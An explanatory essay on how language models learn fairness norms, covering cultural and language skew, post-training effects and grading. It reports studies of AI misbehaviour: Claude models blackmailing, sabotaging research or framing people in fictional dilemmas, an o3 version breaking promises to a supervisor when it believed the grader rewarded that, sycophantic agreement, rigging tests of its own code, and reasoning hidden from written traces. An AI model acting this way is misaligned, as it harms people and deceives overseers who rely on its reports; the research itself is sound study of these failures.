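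Collecting moral judgments directly doesn't remove the skew if the people giving them are all alike. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model that learned from 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly by educated crowd workers in the United States. It also describes a study in which larger models shared people's average preferences about moral dilemmas but followed them almost without exception, while people's answers were more mixed. Suppose 60% of a country's people would split a bonus equally and 40% would reward merit. A model that always splits it equally matches the majority's preference, but if thousands of companies use that model to set bonuses, none of them will reward merit.

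Some of a model's habits may not come from any country. Hosseini and Khanna changed two of their division problems so that every allocation except the perfectly equal one left a much larger gap between the best-off and worst-off person. The models still ignored the equal allocation, which people tend to favour.

The newest broad comparison is by Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models, in seven languages and for 13 countries. Thirteen of the questions concerned economic fairness, work and material conditions. The models answered each question in four ways:

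- in the local language, with no country named
- after hearing that the user came from the country
- as if the model were a person from the country
- as a prediction of what a person from the country would say

Wedgwood and colleagues measured the distance between each answer and the real distribution of local answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared this with the distance of the model's ordinary English answer:

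improvement = distance of English answer − distance of new answer

The English answers were on average 0.31 to 0.37 away from local opinion. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought them, with negative numbers for answers that moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Answers as a local | Predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
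| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Switching languages changed the models' answers, but it brought only Gemini's closer to local opinion on average. Asking for a prediction of local opinion worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well however the prompt mentioned the country. GPT-5.4's predictions closed about a fifth of the distance to local opinion. Models therefore contain more information about other countries' values than their ordinary answers suggest, but a Jordanian user who simply asks in Arabic whether a division is fair may not benefit from it.

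The distances make the models look worse than they are, because each model gave only one answer per question, and one answer can't match a divided population. If 62% of people agree with a statement and 38% disagree, a model that agrees is still 0.38 away. The improvements were concentrated in conspicuous topics such as religion, gender roles and attitudes to work, so they may not extend to subtler questions about who should get what.

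### Does another language bring another norm?

Researchers disagree about whether models take on a different culture in each language. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that GPT's answers emphasised relationships more, and the individual less, in Chinese than in English. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern, according to MIT Sloan. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute this interpretation and suggest that the differences may be statistical artefacts. Wedgwood's results are another reason for caution, because a model's answers can change with the language without becoming more like those of people who speak it.

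The meaning of "yes" also varies between languages. Asked "Isn't it unfair to pay Ben less?", an English speaker who thinks it is unfair will say yes, but in Japanese, "yes" can mean "right, it isn't unfair". Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages about up to 105 short moral stories. For negative questions, scoring only the opening yes or no gave noticeably different results from reading the whole sentence (a typical correlation of 0.67). Judgments from whole sentences agreed much better with those the models gave when they could answer freely (0.94). Researchers who count only the opening yes or no can therefore mistake grammatical differences for moral disagreement.

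Huang and colleagues also removed the judgments that the models shared in each language, to isolate what was distinctive about each model. When models chose between labelled statements, a model's pattern in one language was most like its own pattern in another language in 39 of 48 cases, compared with about five by chance. When they wrote free sentences, this was true in only 15. Models seem to have some moral leanings of their own that persist across languages, though how strong these look depends on whether the models choose between statements or write their own.

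*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) tests fairness more directly by having models play the ultimatum game in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. With one version of the prompt, the second player's earnings differed significantly between languages, and Gujarati differed from both English and Hindi. The first player's earnings did not differ significantly. This suggests that language can affect what players earn, but a result from one version of the prompt is weak evidence that each language has its own norm of fairness.

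When language does matter, the model may reflect whoever publishes most in that language. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Similarly, if employers write most of the online text about wages in some language, a model could learn their idea of a fair wage and present it as the view of that language's speakers.

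Communities that write little about themselves are even harder to represent. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) had a model play the dictator game as a member of each of six small-scale societies, and its answers differed significantly between societies. But anthropologists have written a lot about how such societies share, and the model may have been repeating what these outsiders wrote. It would be less likely to reproduce a custom that nobody has described.

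### What changes after pretraining?

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps distinguish between what the model learned from text and what its developers added. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such pairs using 10,050 decisions by real people in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value with each round, and both got nothing if they never agreed. For each offer a person had received, Shapira and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the person accepting it.

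Base models predicted people's decisions better than their post-trained versions did in 75 of 79 usable comparisons in the bargaining game, and in 213 of 235 across all the games. Giving both versions the same prompt reduced the base models' lead but did not remove it. Models therefore gain detailed knowledge in pretraining of how people respond to good and bad offers, including how they retaliate, and post-training seems to make some of that knowledge less accessible.

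Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what people approve of. In one-round games, post-trained models predicted better by about four to one, but their predictions were also closer to Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. In the dictator game, the equilibrium for a player who cares only about money is to keep everything, which few people would call fair. The results therefore show that post-training moves predictions towards the equilibrium, but not that it moves them towards fairness. They also concern what models predict people will do, which may differ from what the models would do themselves.

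Post-training shifts different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models weigh personal preferences against cultural norms. Compared with their base versions, the post-trained Llama gave more weight to personal preferences and Qwen slightly more, while DeepSeek and Mistral gave more weight to cultural norms. So if a user wants to divide an inheritance equally in a community where the eldest child gets the most, the advice she gets may depend on which company's model she asks.

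A model may also judge fairly and then act differently. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested this with OLMo 3, an open model, by comparing the probability it gave to breaking a moral rule when judging a situation and when choosing how to act in it. The base model gave 4.1 percentage points more probability to breaking the rule when it chose an action than when it judged. In matching scenarios with no incentive to break the rule, the difference was 2.4 points, so the incentive accounted for only part of it.

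The gap remained after post-training. The stage of post-training in which the model learns from people's preferences between answers also moved the model about one percentage point towards the option that benefited it, even when nothing was at stake. These effects are small, and the exact numbers are hard to compare because the base model had to answer in a different format. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that pretraining teaches a model to recognise what is right and post-training then makes it act accordingly.

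Post-training can even strengthen an influence that works against fairness. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified the components in a model that make it agree with a user's stated opinion. The base model already had these components, but the ten strongest in the post-trained model had more than twice their original effect. The components that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed. If the same happens when a model divides money, post-training will make the model give more weight to a manager's remark that he would love his friend to get more, without changing its knowledge that equal work deserves equal pay.

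A model's behavior can still change after training. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that models often showed a strong preference for fairness in the dictator game, but that their behavior depended significantly on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

To measure how easily training can change a fairness norm, researchers could make three copies of one base model and train each on a different rule (equality, merit or need), using the same stories with different divisions. If all three copies learned equally fast, pretraining would have given the base model little preference among the rules. If the merit copy needed ten times as many examples, the base model must have favoured another rule. The researchers would also have to test the copies on unfamiliar divisions, because a model that has learned a rule for splitting bonuses may not apply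 it to inheritances.

### Do reasons carry further than examples?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied this kind of carry-over for more serious misconduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material, with amounts given in tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), and measured how often each copy misbehaved.

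| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

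Training on examples of good behaviour had little effect on its own, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons to the examples made them work much better. Training on advice needed only about a twenty-eighth of the data to work as well as the largest set of test-like examples, even though in the advice the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

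Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. The last row of the table complicates this, because the advice had almost no effect without the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Discussing ethics is therefore not enough on its own. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, but it may also have improved the advice in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

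The equivalent for a model that divides bonuses would be to train it on conversations about dividing other things. In one, it might explain to a user why their sister, who is abroad, should still get her share of their mother's furniture. If the model learned from this that being absent doesn't cancel a claim, it could apply the same reasoning to a worker on sick leave.

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model tends to revert to what pretraining taught it to expect. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a science-fiction plot. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of this kind of training lasted through later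 reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that a grader scores highly more common.

If the same is true of fairness, the cultural skew of the training text will matter most in cases developers didn't anticipate. A model might follow its developers' policy on bonuses anywhere in the world, but apply a largely American idea of fairness when a village asks how to share water from a well.

Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in these particular tests. Kutasov and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Seven months later, however, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.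 Both accounts can be right, since some methods may generalise well even if most don't. Fairness may also be harder to teach than not blackmailing people, because an unfair split can look ordinary.

### Fair because someone is grading

Reinforcement learning can change a model's fairness even if the grader never considers fairness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form:

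change in the average of a trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is how much of the trait an answer has, and w is how strongly training favours that answer. Their covariance, Cov, is positive if favoured answers tend to have more of the trait and negative if they tend to have less.

Suppose a manager hints that he wants his friend to get more of a bonus. Half of a model's answers split the bonus equally (z = 1) and half favour the friend (z = 0). The grader scores only how satisfied the manager is, giving 0.6 to equal splits and 0.8 to the others, and each round of training makes answers more or less common in proportion to their scores. The covariance between z and the score is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.05. Dividing this by the average score of 0.7 gives about −0.07, so the share of equal splits falls from 50% to 43%. After ten rounds it is about 5%.

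Real training is more complicated, but a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* behaved as the equation predicts. Traits that the reward ignored became more common if they tended to occur with rewarded behaviour and less common if they tended to occur without it. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread, however useful it would have been. So a model that never suggests dividing resources by need won't start just because a grader would have rewarded it.

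Better graders would solve this problem, but a model could still learn to split bonuses equally either because that is fair or because it expects the grader to approve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Models with either motive act the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so training can't select for the first motive.

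A model can seek reward without cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could rig the tests of its own code but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as the developers wanted, but not for the reason they wanted.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cares about its developers' wishes, or about keeping promises, should not become more likely to break its promise because the grader rewards finishing the task.

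They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could look either very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 also increasingly sided with the grader as training continued, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. Training a different model to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

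Training on many kinds of tasks may encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. *Physics of RL* derives a similar hypothesis from a simple mathematical model. A habit of splitting bonuses equally earns a reward only when there is a bonus to split, whereas working out what the grader will score highly can earn one in any task.

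This is hard to reconcile with another of Kutasov's findings, that more varied safety training made good behaviour carry over better. Variety discourages narrow habits, but the model could then learn either a principle of fairness or skill at predicting what graders will reward. Tests that only check whether the model behaves well in new situations can't show which it learned if it treats those situations as graded too. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

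Reinforcement learning may not always have the effect seen in o3. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so the evidence is limited, but it is a reason not to assume that every developer's training produces reward-seekers. The o3 versions also had no safety training, which might have counteracted the tendency.

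Højmark's method would work for fairness too. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward equal pay for equal work, and another that graders reward pleasing the manager. If the first copy split a bonus equally 95% of the time and the second 90%, the norm would be reasonably robust. If the second did so only 20% of the time, the model's fairness would depend mainly on expected approval. A company could then make the model unfair just by changing the model's information about what the company checks.

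### Rejecting prejudice and still favouring a name

People can sincerely reject prejudice and still favour applicants with familiar names, and models show a similar inconsistency. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025) tested eight post-trained models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. Such models can do well when asked directly about prejudice, but these eight reproduced many common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health when they had to pair words with social groups. They showed similar biases when choosing between two people for a role.

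Newer work finds that models are inconsistent when they judge fairness itself. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) wrote 550 sentences in 27 versions each, differing only in gender or pronoun. Models from six families, including GPT, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek, judged whether each sentence described something fair. These changes significantly affected their judgments, and all six families shared some biases.

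Not every such change is a bias. A careful human judge might also treat "I took the bigger share" and "you took the bigger share" differently, because the first is a confession and the second is an accusation. Giving different verdicts for "he took the bigger share" and "she took the bigger share" is much harder to defend.

Models can also give different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues found this difference in models they had trained on documents about Claude's constitution, and it persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model's statement that it values equal treatment may therefore be better evidence of the character it has learned to play than of what it will do.

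Ordinary grading is poorly suited to closing this gap. Suppose a model sets bonuses for a large company and gives women an average of $480 and men with the same records an average of $500. Each decision comes with a sensible explanation, so a grader who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong. Training on those grades can reward the model for explanations that sound fair, but not for treating people alike across decisions.

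Graders could instead see each record twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and mark the model down for any difference between its two answers. Auditors can use the same comparison on a finished model. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of about 100 dollars, auditors would need around 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 20 dollars. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so reading a model's reasoning is a poorer substitute for this comparison than it used to be.
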